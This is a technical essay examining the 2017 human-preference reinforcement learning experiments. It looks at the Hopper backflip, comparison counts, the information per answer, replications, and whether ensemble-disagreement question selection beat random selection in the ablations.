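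The evidence from Enduro is stronger because the gap was so large. The agent with human raters played well, while those with simulated answers averaged zero over three runs. The 2018 human runs were also single runs, but the evidence of misleading rewards in Pong and Breakout includes more than low scores. Ibarz and colleagues inspected the learned rewards directly and found that they did not follow the game's score.

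The 2017 experiments tried only one number of human comparisons per task, so nobody knows how few would have been enough. The Hopper might have learned to hop from 300, or 700 might have been barely enough.

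## The backflip and other behaviours that had no score

The method is meant to teach behaviours that have no programmed score. Christiano and colleagues tried it on three of them, using the same settings as before.

With 900 comparisons, the Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. Each behaviour took less than an hour of rating. The third agent needed about 1,300 comparisons to learn to stay level with the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them.

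The researchers answered all the questions themselves and judged success by watching the agents. They published videos but no failure rates or repeat runs. The figures therefore show only how many comparisons were enough on one occasion, for people who knew the system well. Leike and colleagues make the result sound more impressive when they cite the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach with 30 minutes of feedback. Experts rated the backflip, and 900 answers in 30 minutes would allow two seconds for each, while contractors needed three to five.

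On ordinary Enduro, the same learning algorithm had made no progress with 5,500 simulated comparisons, but it learned to keep level with other cars within 4 million frames, less than a tenth of the length of the standard Atari runs. This goal was probably easier to discover, because an agent can drive beside another car for a moment long before it can overtake one. The goal also conflicts with the game's score, so the agent can't have learned it from any trace of that score. The agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for much of the episode, although changes in the background disrupted this.

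### An hour of answers and 70 hours of practice

At the contractors' pace, 900 answers would take 45 to 75 minutes. The researchers finished in under an hour, so they averaged less than four seconds per answer.

Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the rater saw 45 minutes of footage in total, about 1 percent of the agent's roughly 70 hours of experience. At least a quarter of that footage probably contained nothing like a backflip, because under the standard settings for robots, the first 225 comparisons came from an untrained policy moving at random.

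### Whether 900 answers are 900 bits

OpenAI said the backflip needed "900 bits of feedback". Leike and colleagues wrote "pieces of feedback", and OpenAI may have meant only that. But in information theory, a bit is the information in the answer to a two-way question when both answers are equally likely. Nine hundred two-way answers contain at most 900 bits, and fewer if the rater makes mistakes or the answers are predictable.

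Suppose a fraction $p$ of the answers, scattered at random, are the wrong way round. The most that one answer can then convey is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

The 2017 reward model's allowance for random answers implies an error rate of $p = 0.05$, for which the formula gives about 0.71 bits per answer, or about 640 bits for all 900. Nobody measured the error rate on the backflip. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a study of ten people who worked with reinforcement learning, in which 12.8 percent of their comparisons of ordinary Hopper movement contradicted the true reward. At that rate, 900 answers would carry at most about 400 bits.

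Errors lose less information when it is clear which pairs they can affect. If the rater guessed at random on an identifiable tenth of the pairs and was always right on the rest, 5 percent of the answers would again be wrong, but the 810 answers to the remaining pairs could still provide a full bit each. Predictable answers provide less information, which is one reason to choose questions carefully. If the reward model accurately puts the probability of one answer at 90 percent, asking the question adds only 0.47 bits on average.

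Allowing ties raises the maximum information per answer because it adds a third option. If left, right and tie were equally common, an error-free answer would carry 1.58 bits, and 900 answers would carry about 1,430 bits. Ties stop helping once they make up more than about 77 percent of answers, because each answer then carries less than one bit on average. Christiano and colleagues also say that ties are informative as long as there aren't too many. The number of ties in the backflip run is unknown, so 640 bits is the limit for two-way answers with 5 percent errors, not an estimate of what the rater conveyed.

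Even 900 bits is only about 113 characters of plain text, while a single reward model for the Hopper has about 5,200 adjustable weights. The answers could not have determined those weights one by one. They only had to distinguish better attempts from worse ones, because the agent learned by practising in the simulator how to move three joints to turn the robot over.

### The reward that OpenAI wrote by hand

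Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to construct a reward for these behaviours by hand. For the backflip, OpenAI did it in two hours and published the result in its announcement of the paper. With the variables renamed, the reward at each time step is

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,m + 0.05\,b)$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, $h$ is the torso's height, and $b$ is the robot's backward speed. The variable $m$ measures how hard the motors are driving the movement. The code calculates it by multiplying the torque at each of the three joints by that joint's turning speed and adding the results.

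Because $\omega$ multiplies everything else, a robot that does not rotate gets no reward. As long as the bracket is positive, rotating forwards gives a negative reward. The sum of $\omega$ over time measures how far the torso has turned, so the main part of the formula roughly counts backflips. The height term makes a turn in the air worth more than a roll along the floor. At a height of 1.5, it raises the reward by 45 percent. The formula has no term for landing upright.

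The formula is slightly more complicated than the rewards of the benchmark tasks, which were at most second-degree polynomials. It is third-degree because it includes the product of the torso's rotation, a torque and a joint's speed. Using it also requires changing the standard Hopper. According to the task description in *PROF* (2025), a project that has language models write reward code, an episode ends when the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), so the robot could never complete a flip. The 2017 team had already removed that rule from its robot tasks.

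OpenAI found the flip trained on this formula "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human answers. That is the developers' own opinion of two videos, and the difference in time, two hours against less than one, is based on a single attempt at each method. Still, the formula shows that a programmer could write a reward for a backflip. Using human comparisons saved the work of finding suitable terms and weights.

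Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, later used the formula to score several agents. An agent trained directly on it scored 19,860 points and completed two backflips in eight seconds. Another, trained on people's ratings of how closely it imitated a video, also completed two but scored only 3,365. Since both completed the same number of flips, most of the gap must come from the terms in the bracket, probably the motor term. An agent can evidently gain many points by moving its joints energetically, which would also explain a less elegant flip.

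### Why so few answers may have been enough

The Hopper's reward model received only 14 numbers, and some of them, such as the torso's rotation speed, bear directly on a backflip. On Atari, the reward model received four images of 84 by 84 pixels and had more than ten times as many weights. The Hopper's smaller input plausibly saved many comparisons, but the team didn't test this by teaching the backflip from pixels. The Enduro agent learned from pixels with only about 1,300 comparisons, so learning from images does not always require several thousand.

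OpenAI called the backflip simple to judge but challenging to specify. That sounds right, although there are no measurements of how consistently people compare such clips. Leike and colleagues describe the rater's job as choosing the clip that best shows steps towards the goal. A robot that tips backwards can therefore win a comparison before any robot has completed a flip, and one that turns further can win the next. Such partial credit probably helped both here and on the Ant task, but both claims are conjectures.

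There is better evidence that the timing of the questions helped. After the first 225 comparisons, the other 675 arrived while the agent was learning, so the rater could judge its first half-turns and later its landings. The schedule halved the rate of questions once the agent had taken 2 million steps. A 1.5-second clip contained between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the robot, so the run's 70 hours would be between 2.5 and 10 million steps. If the researchers kept to the schedule, half of the 675 answers arrived in the first 30 to 40 percent of the run. The 2017 team tested whether it helped to keep asking questions during training, but only on the benchmark tasks.

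Disagreement selection may also have helped, but the team did not train a backflip with randomly chosen pairs for comparison.

Finally, the published runs may have been lucky. Results vary a lot between runs with the same settings, and the researchers do not say how many attempts they made. If some attempts failed, the average number of comparisons per successful backflip could be well above 900.

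### Attempts to repeat the results

OpenAI released a version of the system called RL-Teacher in August 2017. It contained a reward model, example agents and a web page for rating clips. Excluding the agents, it was fewer than 1,000 lines of code. The documentation, *rl-teacher*, has a gallery of tricks that includes a Hopper backflip, a ballet-dancing Walker and a tap-dancing Cheetah. It describes all the videos as cherry-picked and gives no number of comparisons for any of them.

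The worked examples in the documentation do include comparison counts. One trains a Hopper to hop with 1,400 simulated comparisons. Another asks a person for 175 comparisons of a randomly moving Reacher, a quarter of the 700 used in 2017, and then one more every few seconds with no limit. The documentation describes the release as implementing the full 2017 system but mentions neither an ensemble nor disagreement selection, so it provides no evidence that choosing the questions helped with the release's backflip.

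Matthew Rahtz, the programmer who reproduced the system on Pong, also taught an agent to keep level with other cars in Enduro. He collected 500 comparisons of random play in about an hour and went on answering during another hour of training. If he kept the same pace, he gave about 1,000 answers in total, close to the 1,300 of the 2017 run. He took about seven seconds per answer, longer than the 2017 contractors. He also made the task easier by ending each episode before the weather changed, which avoided the background changes that had confused the original agent.

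Rahtz used a single reward model and chose clips at random. In his early experiments, random selection seemed to succeed more often than disagreement selection, although he does not say how many runs he compared. He also left out the assumption that 10 percent of answers are random and the falling rate of questions. Keeping level in Enduro evidently required none of these. He suspected that it might not require much generalisation by the reward model either, since the rater ends up judging nearly every position a car can have on the track. Answering the questions was a small part of the project, which took eight months according to his *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*.

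Gandhi and colleagues repeated the backflip experiment with 350 human comparisons. Their agent managed one flip in eight seconds and scored 2,064 on OpenAI's formula. This suggests that 350 comparisons can be enough for a single flip but perhaps not for a reliable series. They used 200 of them on random movement and only 150 on what the agent did after it began to learn, so a different split might have worked better.

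*Interactive Groupwise Comparison* reports teaching a Hopper to do a double backflip in 34 minutes, using 1,032 comparisons. The person giving feedback made fewer than 1,032 separate judgements, because they sorted similar clips into two groups and said which group was better, and the program turned each answer into several pairs. The program suggested groups on which its reward models disagreed, but the person could choose others.

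Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, paid members of the public to teach a Hopper to flip. Its *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* sets a budget of 9,000 comparisons, recommends having three to five people answer each one, and picks clips at random. Toloka fixed the budget in advance, used a different learning algorithm, and relied on raters who were new to the task and could not answer "tie", so the budget does not show that random selection needs ten times as many comparisons.

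| Hopper backflip | Comparisons | Raters | Choice of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 900 | the researchers | disagreement | repeated flips, landing upright |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 350 | people | no method given | one flip in 8 seconds |
| *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 1,032, derived from group judgements | the researchers | the rater's own choice, with suggestions based on disagreement | double flip |
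| Toloka | budget of 9,000 | crowd workers | random | flips, shown on video |

A later team taught a Hopper to backflip with 50 human comparisons, while the 2017 system used 900. The team let the robot explore on its own before asking the first question, and used an algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience.

None of these projects trained the same backflip agent once with chosen pairs and once with random ones, and their runs differ in too many other ways to settle whether disagreement selection helped. A direct test would need no human raters, because a program can answer the questions using OpenAI's formula. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, trained a backflip this way, choosing questions by how informative they expected each one to be, but they did not repeat the run with random questions.

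## How the system chose which clips to show, and what theory says about the choice

A reward model learns most from an answer it could not have predicted. A single model assigns a probability to each possible answer but doesn't show how reliable that probability is. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained several models and prioritized pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed. They called this rule a "crude approximation" to asking the most valuable questions, and reported that it made the agents worse on some tasks.

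### From candidate pairs to questions

The system used three reward models with the same structure. Selection worked as follows:

1. For each model, the system drew a training set at random from the answered comparisons. The set was as large as the database, but a comparison could come up more than once, so on average about 37 percent of the comparisons were missing from it.
2. The system fitted each model to its own training set.
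3. It cut clips from the agent's recent behaviour and formed ten times as many pairs as the rater would see.
4. Each model predicted the rater's choice for every candidate pair.
5. The system calculated the variance of the three predictions for each pair and sent the pairs with the highest variance to the rater.

The ensemble also supplied the agent's reward. The system put the three models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them, so removing the ensemble changes the reward as well as the choice of questions.

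Choosing the clips added little computation. In an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons, each model had to score 55,000 candidate pairs, or 2.75 million steps of play. The models already had to score all 50 million steps of the run to provide the reward.

Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the rater will prefer clip 1. The mean $\bar p$ is 0.5, and the variance is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(p_i-\bar p)^2 = \frac{0.16+0+0.16}{3} \approx 0.107$$

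For another pair, the models predict 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45. The mean is again 0.5, but the variance is only about 0.002, so the rule ranks the first pair higher. For the first pair, two of the models make confident and opposite predictions, so the human's answer will contradict at least one of them. For the second, all three predictions are close to 0.5, and the answer will probably change the models less.

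Allowing for raters who answer at random 10 percent of the time does not change this ranking. It moves every prediction 10 percent closer to 0.5, which multiplies every variance by 0.81.

### When the system asked

After the opening batch from an untrained policy (a quarter of the comparisons on the robot tasks, 500 on Atari), the system asked questions at a falling rate. On the robot tasks, the rate after $T$ frames of training was proportional to

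$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T+2\times 10^6}$$

On Atari, it was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\times 10^6}{T+5\times 10^6}$$

and the system lowered it in steps, once every 5 million frames. If a frame here means one time step of the agent, a run with 5,500 comparisons began with about one question per 2,500 steps and ended with about one per 27,000. Around half of the 5,000 later answers arrived in the first 10 to 12 million of the 50 million steps.

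Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons at a falling rate because they wanted a good reward model early on, since a policy can learn bad behavior from a poor one. But the falling rate may not be important. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons, tried constant, falling and rising rates with the same total number of questions. They used a newer learning algorithm and a simulated rater that made no mistakes, and ran each setting ten times. In most of their tasks, neither a falling nor a rising rate gave a big gain over a constant one.

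Before the first answers arrive, the models differ only in their random starting weights, so their disagreement has nothing to do with the task. Under this schedule, disagreement can therefore inform the choice of at most 525 of the 700 robot comparisons and 5,000 of the 5,500 Atari comparisons.

### Votes or probabilities

The worked example assumed that the system compared probabilities, but the 2017 paper can be read another way. Christiano and colleagues wrote that each model predicts "which segment will be preferred", which could mean that it only picks one of the clips, without giving a probability.

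Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used the voting version in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. If a fraction $p$ of the models votes for clip 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$. With three models, the variance is either 0, when they are unanimous, or 2/9 (about 0.222), when they split two to one. Lee and colleagues instead used the variance of the predicted probabilities, which can take any value from 0 to 2/9.

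The two versions can choose quite different pairs. Predictions of 0.9, 0.51 and 0.1 amount to a two-to-one vote, as do 0.55, 0.51 and 0.45, so voting gives both sets the same score, although the variance of the probabilities is about sixty times as large in the first. Predictions of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 are a unanimous vote and score zero, but their variance is about sixteen times that of 0.55, 0.51 and 0.45.

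Voting also leaves most candidates tied. Suppose the system has 1,000 candidates and needs 100. If the models split on 300 of them, the system can't rank those 300 by votes and has to pick 100 of them arbitrarily. If they split on only 40, it has to pick the other 60 arbitrarily from the unanimous pairs. With three models, voting is therefore closer to filtered random selection than to a ranking.

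Probabilities seem the more natural reading, because the reward models already produce them and looking for the "highest variance" makes little sense with only two possible values. But the published description is ambiguous, and a result for one version may not hold for the other.

### Query by committee

The idea of asking questions on which models disagree dates from 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed it for two simple learning problems in *Query by Committee*. Their committee is an even number of models, each drawn at random from all the models that fit the answers so far. The learner looks for a question that splits the committee in half.

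In one of their problems, a player has to find a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming points and hearing whether each is too high or too low. Naming the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it every time, so ten questions shrink it to 1/1,024. After ten random points, the interval is still about 1/6 long on average, and reaching an average of 1/1,024 would take roughly 2,000. Random points are less efficient because most of them fall outside the remaining interval, where the answer is already certain. A committee comes close to the midpoint strategy without calculating a midpoint. Its members guess numbers inside the interval, and a point with half of the guesses on either side tends to be near the middle.

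The midpoint is easy to find in this game, but for most models nobody can calculate which question would halve the set of possibilities. A committee is useful in practice because it avoids that calculation. As the committee grows, the information from each answer approaches one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide.

Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for the perceptron, a classifier whose output depends on whether the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The error eventually fell exponentially with the number of questions when a committee chose them, but only in inverse proportion to that number when they were chosen at random. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that a committee of two is enough for an exponential fall, provided that the information from each answer stays above some fixed positive amount.

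For the perceptron, however, a two-member committee did hardly better than random questions until it had asked about as many questions as the perceptron had weights. A reward model for the Hopper has about 5,200 weights and received 700 answers. The comparison is rough, because a neural network is not a perceptron and its number of weights is not a good measure of how much it has to learn, but it is a reason not to expect exponential gains from so few answers.

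The analysis also assumes that the answers are never wrong, that some setting of the model reproduces all of them exactly, and that the committee is a fair sample of the settings that do. The 2017 system did not meet these conditions. Even when they hold, disputed questions become rare as the models improve, and the time needed to find one grows in inverse proportion to the error. The 2017 system examined only ten candidates for every question it asked, so late in training it might have found few real disputes among them.

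### Disagreement, entropy and information gain

When answers can be wrong, a learner has to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more answers would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers themselves, which remains however much data is collected. For example, two clips may be so similar that a rater might choose either.

Three measures of uncertainty treat these differently. Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the models' predictions for a pair and $\bar p$ their mean. Disagreement is the variance:

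$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, whatever the cause. For a probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It reaches its maximum of one bit at $p=0.5$. A learner can apply it to the mean prediction $\bar p$ or, as in one of the methods that Lee and colleagues tested, to the output of a single model. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that each model would still have if it were the correct one:

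$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

The subtracted term is the aleatoric part, so $I$ estimates the epistemic part. Shin and colleagues explain that $I$ is high when each model assigns a high probability to one answer but the models strongly disagree on which answer.

| Predictions | Disagreement | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.354 |
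| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.0067 | 1.00 | 0.019 |
| 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 0.15, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.37 | 0.040 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish between the first three pairs, and a learner that relied on it would ask many questions about pairs that are nearly tied. Disagreement and information gain are both far higher for the pair with contradictory predictions. The last pair has about half the disagreement of the pair above the 0.55 row but about twice the information gain, so the two measures rank these two pairs in opposite orders. The difference between 1 and 15 percent is small in absolute terms, but a surprising answer would be strong evidence against the model that predicted 1 percent.

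In the setting of Seung and colleagues, the choice between these measures hardly matters. Each committee member's prediction $p_i$ is either 0 or 1, so every $H(p_i)$ is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the vote. All three measures are then highest for an even split. With real raters, disagreement is a reasonable substitute for information gain when the mean prediction is near 0.5, but a poorer one when the mean is far from 0.5.

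All of these measures depend on the quality of the ensemble. In theory, the $p_i$ should come from a representative sample of the reward models that are plausible given the answers. Three networks fitted to resampled data only roughly approximate such a sample.

### What an answer is worth to the agent

Learning about the reward is useful only if it improves the agent's behaviour, so even a perfect measure of information would not measure what the agent needs. Suppose the best behaviour the agent knows is worth 10 points, and another is worth either 4 or 14, with equal probability. Without asking, the agent should stay with the first, since the other is worth only 9 on average. If it learns the value first, it will switch when the value is 14 and stay when it is 4, for an average of 12, so the answer is worth 2 points. Now suppose the other behaviour is worth either −6 or 4. The uncertainty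 is just as great, but the agent would stay with the first behaviour in either case, so the answer is worth nothing.

Akrour and colleagues built this reasoning into *APRIL*. They scored a possible demonstration $u$ by its expected utility of selection,

$$\text{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\langle w,u^*\rangle)\big]$$

Here $u^*$ is the best demonstration so far, $w$ is a set of weights consistent with the expert's rankings, and $\langle w,u\rangle$ is the value of $u$ under those weights. In the example, the behaviour that might be worth 14 would score 12, and the one that could never win would score 10. Their stated aim was a competent policy, and an accurate estimate of the expert's preferences was only a means to it.

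Averaging over all consistent weights was intractable even for their simple linear functions, so they used an approximation that fits one set of weights for each way the expert might answer. They tested it on artificial ranking problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, and random selection caught up with it as the number of dimensions rose.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2016, studied an agent that has to pay each time it wants to see its reward. One of their estimates of what the reward information is worth is

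$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi_{\text{informed}})-V(\pi_{\text{ignorant}})\big]$$

The value of information is how much better the agent is expected to perform if it chooses its policy with the information rather than without it. Calculating this exactly, allowing for all future questions, is impractical even when the agent only chooses repeatedly among a few options, each with a fixed chance of reward. With $K$ options and $n$ rounds, the number of situations to consider grows as $n^{2K}$, which is on the order of 100 million for two options and 100 rounds.

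Looking only one question ahead takes much less computation, but it tends to make the agent stop asking too soon. A single answer seldom changes which option looks best, so its value appears to be zero, even when ten answers together would change the agent's choice. Krueger and colleagues therefore had the agent estimate how many answers it would take to change its choice, and compare the total penalty for asking with the loss it could expect from committing now.

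In these simple problems, the best plan is to ask questions for a while and then stop for good, because an answer is worth less when there is less time left to use it. That supports asking many questions early, as in the 2017 schedule. The rate of questions in that schedule never fell to zero, which also makes sense, because the agent kept reaching situations that no rater had seen.

To properly estimate the value of asking about one pair of clips, the 2017 system would have had to refit the reward model to each possible answer, then retrain the policy on each refitted model. Christiano and colleagues cited earlier work on value of information and described choosing pairs this way as the ideal, but left it for future research.

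The 2017 rule was modelled most directly on *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), in which a robot hand learned to grasp a box from numerical ratings. The reward model in that system was a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty along with each prediction. The 2014 system had two features that the 2017 rule lacks. It looked for outcomes that might be especially good as well as uncertain ones, and it asked for a rating only when the model's uncertainty exceeded the estimated noise in the expert's ratings by a set factor. In a simulated reaching task, raising that factor from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions with only a moderate effect on performance. The 2017 rule instead ranks candidates against each other and sends the top tenth, even if the models agree on all of them.

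### A problem on which random questions fail

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal argument against random selection. In its setting, each question consists of a context, such as a prompt for a language model, and two possible responses. The paper constructs a problem with $N$ contexts in which the reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha\sqrt3/2$.

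In all contexts but one, the better response scores 1 higher than the other on the first feature and the same on the second. In the remaining context, it scores 1/2 lower on the first feature and $\sqrt3/2$ higher on the second. With the weights applied, the better response's total is $\alpha/2$ higher in every context.

If a learner asks $T$ questions about randomly drawn contexts, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, it will probably never draw the odd context. If $\alpha$ is also large, the rater will probably choose the better response every time, so the learner will see only evidence that the first feature is good. Among weights of the same overall size as the true ones, the best fit is then $\alpha$ on the first feature and 0 on the second. These weights pick the better response in every ordinary context. In the odd context, they score the better response $\alpha/2$ below the worse one,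 so the learner picks the worse one and loses $\alpha/2$.

With $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$, the probability of this failure is at least $1-2T/N$. For 10,000 contexts and 100 questions, the probability is at least 98 percent, and the loss is about 9.2.

Das and colleagues proposed choosing the question whose features the earlier questions have covered least. On this problem, their method would reach the odd context within two questions. They also proved that its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ whenever the reward is a weighted sum of known features. But the bound contains a factor that grows steeply with the size of the weights. In the example with 100 questions, where random selection fails, that factor exceeds 1,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

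The proof shows that random selection can fail, but not that such failures are common. It measures the learner's loss in its worst context. In the example, the loss averaged over all 10,000 contexts is less than 0.001. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise this worst-case measure for ignoring how hard a particular problem is. The worst case may still be the right measure for a robot that fails only in one rare and dangerous situation, but it usually isn't when the goal is a high average game score.

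Zhao and Jun also object to always asking about the pair of clips with the widest uncertainty. Suppose a learner estimates with high confidence that the first clip in a pair earns between 1 and 5 more reward than the second. That range is wide, but the first clip is better at every value in it. For another pair, the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so either clip could be better. If the goal is to predict which clip a rater will prefer, it is more useful to ask about this pair, even though its range is narrower.

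The voting version of the 2017 rule comes closer to this advice, because it ignores a pair of clips when all the models prefer the same one, however much their probabilities differ. But knowing the order of every pair may not be enough, because an agent often needs to know how much better one outcome is, for instance when deciding whether a large gain justifies a risk.

### Where the shortcut can go wrong

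With only three models, chance can hide real disagreement. Suppose a fifth of all plausible reward models would prefer clip 2 and the rest clip 1. Three models drawn at random would be unanimous 52 percent of the time, and the disagreement would go unnoticed. Chance can also exaggerate disagreement. When the system picks the pairs with the highest variance from a large set of candidates, it favours pairs on which its three models happen to differ more than a larger ensemble would.

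More models would not help if they were all wrong in the same way. In the problem constructed by Das and colleagues, every answer the random learner receives is identical, so resampling the answers produces the same training set each time. Three models fitted to these sets would all put their weight on the first feature and predict the wrong response in the odd context with high confidence. Because their predictions would match, disagreement selection would not favor questions about that context.

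Neural networks can also differ because each starts from its own random weights, and Shin and colleagues found that different starting weights were enough to produce a diverse ensemble. But the networks may not differ on the clips that a rater most needs to see. If an agent discovers a trick that all three models overrate, the rule will tend to pass over clips of that trick. Random selection would show the trick as often as it occurs in recent play, which could be very often once the agent has learned to exploit it.

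The models' predictions may also differ on things that have no bearing on good behaviour. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, an agent has to walk down a long corridor that forks at the end, so only the rewards of the two final positions can affect its decision. A rule based on uncertainty alone would also select questions about the corridor. Similarly, the models' predictions may differ widely on which of two awkward poses is better for a fallen Hopper, although a good policy would avoid both. Drawing clips from recent behaviour reduces the number of wasted questions because it excludes situations the agent hasn't reached, but early in training most of the situations it reaches are poor.

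Another weakness is that the system scored each pair separately. If the models disagree about one kind of fall, many pairs that show it will have a high variance. The system may then send a whole batch of near-identical questions before it has learned from the first answer, and the batch can provide little more information than a single question. Lee and colleagues describe a remedy that the 2017 system did not have. It first keeps the most uncertain candidates, then uses the distance between the clips' states to pick a varied subset.

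Finally, the pairs on which the models disagree may also be hard for people to judge. When Lee and colleagues had a simulated rater declare close pairs equal, selection by uncertainty produced more of these ties than random selection did, although the agents still performed better in that test. A human rater who presses "can't tell" provides no data. Wrong answers can also make the models disagree, because resampling may put a mistaken answer into one model's training set twice and leave it out of another's. Asking about similar clips will then help to correct the mistake if the rater can judge them reliably. But if the clips are hard to judge, the new answers will be noisy too, and the models may keep disagreeing, which would lead the rule to select more clips of the same kind.

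## The 2017 ablations: what happened when questions were picked at random

Christiano and colleagues compared chosen questions with random ones on the benchmark tasks, but nobody did so for the backflip agent. The comparison was one of six ablations, experiments that each change one part of a system to see what that part contributed.

A simulated rater answered all the questions. On the robot tasks, each version of the system had 700 comparisons, and the team averaged five runs. On Atari, each version had 5,500 comparisons, except the one that asked everything at the start, which had 5,000. The team averaged three Atari runs per curve, except for one BeamRider curve, which averages two.

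| Version | Change from the full system | Result, as the team described it |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | pairs drawn at random, still three reward models | disagreement selection did harm on some tasks |
| No ensemble | one reward model, pairs drawn at random | no verdict in words |
| No online queries | all comparisons made at the start of training | poor, with bizarre behaviour |
| No regularization | no penalty on large weights in the reward model | no verdict in words |
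| No segments (robots only) | clips of a single time step | many more comparisons needed |
| Target | the rater gives each clip's total reward as a number | much worse on robots, mixed on Atari |

The penalty on large weights discourages the reward model from fitting quirks of a small set of answers. The team tuned it so that the model's loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times its training loss. Without the penalty, the only protection left was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Rahtz's reproduction used dropout without the penalty, and his agent still learned Pong.

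### Three readings of the same graphs

The team published the results as graphs of the agents' scores during training, without a table of final scores. They assess disagreement selection only once, in the description of the method, where they write that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". They don't name those tasks or say how much performance fell, and they don't claim in the text that the rule helped on the others.

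Later readers have described the same graphs differently. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) write that disagreement selection improved sample efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks, which would be about 11 of the 15 (eight robot tasks and seven games). They add that performance varied a lot between environments. In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Clarke (2019) calls the results mixed, with an improvement on some tasks and no significant difference or a loss on others. Clarke is more negative in a later chapter, writing that the 2017 team found no significant improvement over random selection.

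The first two readings are compatible, because a rule that helps on 11 tasks can hurt on some of the other four. They differ mainly in emphasis. Clarke's milder version fits both, but the later one is hard to reconcile with Gleave and Irving's count unless most of the 11 improvements were too small to be significant. That is possible, since none of these authors gives the size of the differences.

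"Helped little" is therefore a doubtful summary of the ablation, because it is about the size of the effect, while the published verdicts are about how many tasks improved. A safer summary is that disagreement selection probably helped on most tasks but could not be relied on to help on any particular one.

Others adopted the rule despite the mixed result. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement the most common way of choosing questions by uncertainty. It attributes the rule's popularity with neural networks to the amount of computation needed for Bayesian methods, which track a distribution over possible models. A method can become standard for that reason even if it is not much better than random selection.

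### How much three or five runs can show

Small numbers of runs make it hard to tell a real effect from luck. Suppose the scores of runs with the same settings have a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs then has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

To be significant at the 5 percent level, a difference in average score has to reach about $1.5s$ with five runs of each version, or about $2.3s$ with three, where $s$ is the standard deviation of scores between runs. If a game's scores typically vary by 1,000 points from run to run, the averages for random and chosen questions would have to differ by about 2,300 points to be significant with three runs of each.

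Clarke had to average 40 runs to reduce the error on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. With 40 runs of each version, a difference of about $0.45s$ is enough to tell them apart. CartPole closely resembles the upright-pole task in the 2017 set, which the team had included as an example of how simple earlier work was. The other tasks may vary more or less than CartPole, but three or five runs are unlikely to be enough for all of them.

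Looking at all the tasks together gives a little more certainty. If disagreement selection made no difference, it would do better on about half of the tasks by chance, and on 11 or more of 15 only about 6 percent of the time. Gleave and Irving's count of "around three quarters" is therefore weak evidence that the rule helped on average. It is weak because the count is approximate and readers must judge which method did better when one curve rises sooner and the other ends higher.

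Luck could also explain the tasks on which the rule seemed to do harm. If the rule improved performance on every task by $0.5s$, random selection would still come out ahead on three or four of the 15, given five runs per version on eight tasks and three on the other seven. Gleave and Irving describe roughly this pattern. The same pattern could arise if the rule helped a lot on some tasks and did harm on others, and averages of so few runs can't distinguish the two explanations.

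### A budget that left little room for improvement

The number of comparisons also made it hard to see any benefit from choosing good questions. With 700 comparisons, the full system nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight robot tasks. If random questions came close to that level too, better ones could raise the score only slightly. A test with 350 comparisons would probably have shown any benefit more clearly.

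Some of the games also left little room for better question selection to help. On BeamRider and Pong, the full system matched or came close to training on the true score with only 3,300 comparisons, so better questions could hardly have raised the final score at 5,500. On Enduro, as Clarke points out, there were few or no clips of good driving for any rule to choose.

The two versions could also differ only in the questions asked after the first batch, because disagreement could not guide the choice until the first answers arrived.

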